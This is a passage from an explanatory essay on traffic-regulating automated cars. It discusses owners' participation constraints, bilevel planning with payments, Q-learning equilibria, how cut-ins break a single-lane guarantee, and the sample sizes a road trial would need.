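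Sometimes the vehicle's gain and the traffic's gain don't conflict. In Braess's network, a shortcut attracts so many drivers that it slows everyone down. At the system optimum, nobody takes the shortcut, and every trip takes three quarters as long as before. All three statements could hold together if the cars also drove safely. Yet each driver could cut another third off the trip time by taking the empty shortcut, so the stricter participation constraint fails even here.

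### Writing the owner's interest into the design

A planner could include the participation constraint directly, together with a payment m_i to each regulating owner:

choose π and the payments to minimise J(π, h), so that U_i(π, h) + m_i ≥ U_i(π₀, h) for every i,

where U_i now leaves out the payment, and h is the human drivers' own best response to π. Economists would recognise a contract. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem, because the planner's problem contains the problems that the drivers solve. The payments also need a budget, or the planner could buy any small gain at any price.

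Bıyık and colleagues' priced taxi routes have this structure, but they guarantee customers only the option of walking, which is much weaker protection than a guarantee based on the trip they would have had without the scheme. That stronger guarantee is hard to apply in practice because nobody knows how long the trip would have taken.

### Why the three parts are hard to combine

A car makes each trip only once, either regulating or not. U_i(π₀, h) must therefore be estimated from a simulation or from other cars, which may have met different traffic. An error of 30 seconds matters little when calculating total travel time, but it is as large as many of the losses that the constraint should prevent. If payments depend on the estimate, owners also have a reason to argue that their trip would have been fast without regulating.

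Human drivers also adapt. A proof covers only the behaviours in H, and the regulating cars may lead drivers to behave in ways outside it. For example, drivers may learn to cut in on cautious cars or move onto the roads that regulating cars have left. H could in principle include every adaptation, but the worst behaviour in such a large set may well eliminate the gain.

The same vehicles can also settle into several equilibria. Chen and colleagues point out that earlier models of mixed traffic implicitly assumed just one. If there is a fast equilibrium and a slow one, J(π, h) has no single value, so a guarantee must either hold for the slow one or come with an explanation of how traffic will reach the fast one.

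Cars that learn separately may not reach any equilibrium. Chen and colleagues train theirs with Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q of the long-run reward for each action in each situation and corrects it after every step:

new Q = old Q + η × (reward + γ × best Q in the next situation − old Q).

Here η sets the size of the correction and γ is the discount factor. For one learner in a world with fixed rules, mathematicians have proved that these estimates converge to the right values, provided it keeps trying every action and the corrections shrink at a suitable rate. The proof doesn't carry over when all the cars learn at once, because each car's world then includes the changing habits of the others. (It also applies to a table of values, whereas Chen and colleagues use a neural network.)

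Suppose 100 automated cars choose each day between two identical roads, and all start on the first. Each learns that the second road is empty. If they all switch the next day, they crowd that road and learn to go back. If they switch one at a time, they settle at 50 on each road. Other conflicts never settle, even when only one vehicle moves at a time. For example, an automated car may prefer the lane without an aggressive driver, while the driver prefers the lane with the cautious car, so each move gives the other a reason to move. Chen and colleagues' simulated traffic did become steady, which is encouraging, but those runs do not prove that independent learners will settle in general.

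### A proof that fails when someone cuts in

Lane changes can undo a guarantee proved for a single lane. The automated car from the earlier wave-absorbing example holds 7 m/s while the car ahead alternates between ten seconds at 9 m/s and ten at 5 m/s. Its spare gap varies between zero and 20 metres, so on a single lane it never has to brake.

Now suppose one driver from the next lane enters the gap at its widest in each cycle. The new car follows the car ahead and takes up 14 metres, or two seconds of driving, which leaves only 6 metres of spare gap.

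1. The automated car holds 7 m/s for three seconds and uses up the 6 metres.
2. It then has to slow to 5 m/s for the remaining seven seconds.
3. The drivers behind brake too, so the wave is back, though weaker.

The automated car now covers 126 metres in each 20-second cycle instead of 140, so its average speed falls from 7 to 6.3 m/s. The vehicles behind it slow to the same speed, and over ten minutes the car and those behind it each lose a minute compared with ordinary driving. As with the cut-ins described earlier, other drivers gain most of that time, so the regulating car is worse off and its participation constraint is violated even if total travel time hardly changes.

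The automated vehicle could close the gap to keep others out, but it would then drive at 9 m/s and later at 5 m/s, passing on the whole wave. Neither closing the gap nor leaving it open gives the result proved for a single lane. Wang and colleagues chose the ring for their theorem partly because it gives perfect control over the average density of traffic, which a cut-in removes.

### Would a trial be enough?

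An engineer could reply that few useful technologies come with a proof of this kind. Ramp meters, for example, came into wide use without a proof that every driver gains. An authority deciding whether to allow cars that regulate traffic may find good measurements from real traffic more useful than a proof about idealised drivers.

This is a reasonable argument for the second and third statements, if the trial is designed to test both. Each morning could consist of half-hour blocks in random order, with pauses between them for traffic to recover:

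- In some blocks, no equipped car regulates.
- In others, all of them do.
- In the rest, the software picks half of the equipped cars at random.

Comparing "none" with "all" tests the system objective and the original participation constraint. The mixed blocks test the stricter constraint, because regulating and non-regulating cars then drive in the same traffic. Cameras would have to record travel times in every lane, because cut-ins shift travel time from one lane to another. The equipped cars should record their own fuel use.

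Measuring the effect on owners takes less data. A standard rule of thumb is that each group needs 16 × (σ/δ)² trips, where σ is the standard deviation of trip times and δ is the smallest difference worth detecting. If trips that start at about the same time have a standard deviation of 60 seconds, detecting a 10-second loss takes 576 trips in each group. A hundred cars, each making one trip a morning, could cover both groups in about 12 mornings.

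The effect on all traffic is harder to detect. Suppose the difference between the "none" and "all" blocks of one morning varies by 6 per cent of total travel time for reasons unrelated to the cars. Detecting a true gain of 2 per cent would then take about 8 × (6/2)² = 72 mornings, or more than three months of weekdays, whereas the Nashville test lasted five days.

A trial can establish only averages and the spread of results. It can show whether the slowest twentieth of regulating trips took longer than the slowest twentieth of ordinary ones, but not whether a particular owner gained on a particular day. Researchers would also have to repeat it after some months, once local drivers had got used to the regulating cars, and its result would apply only to that road and that share of equipped vehicles.

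Collisions are too rare for this approach. If human drivers had one crash per million kilometres, a fleet would need to drive about three million kilometres without a crash to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving 20 kilometres each morning would take 1,500 mornings, or almost six years of weekdays. For collisions, a barrier function with realistic braking limits is more practical evidence, and a trial is better suited to measuring the time and fuel of everyone on the road.
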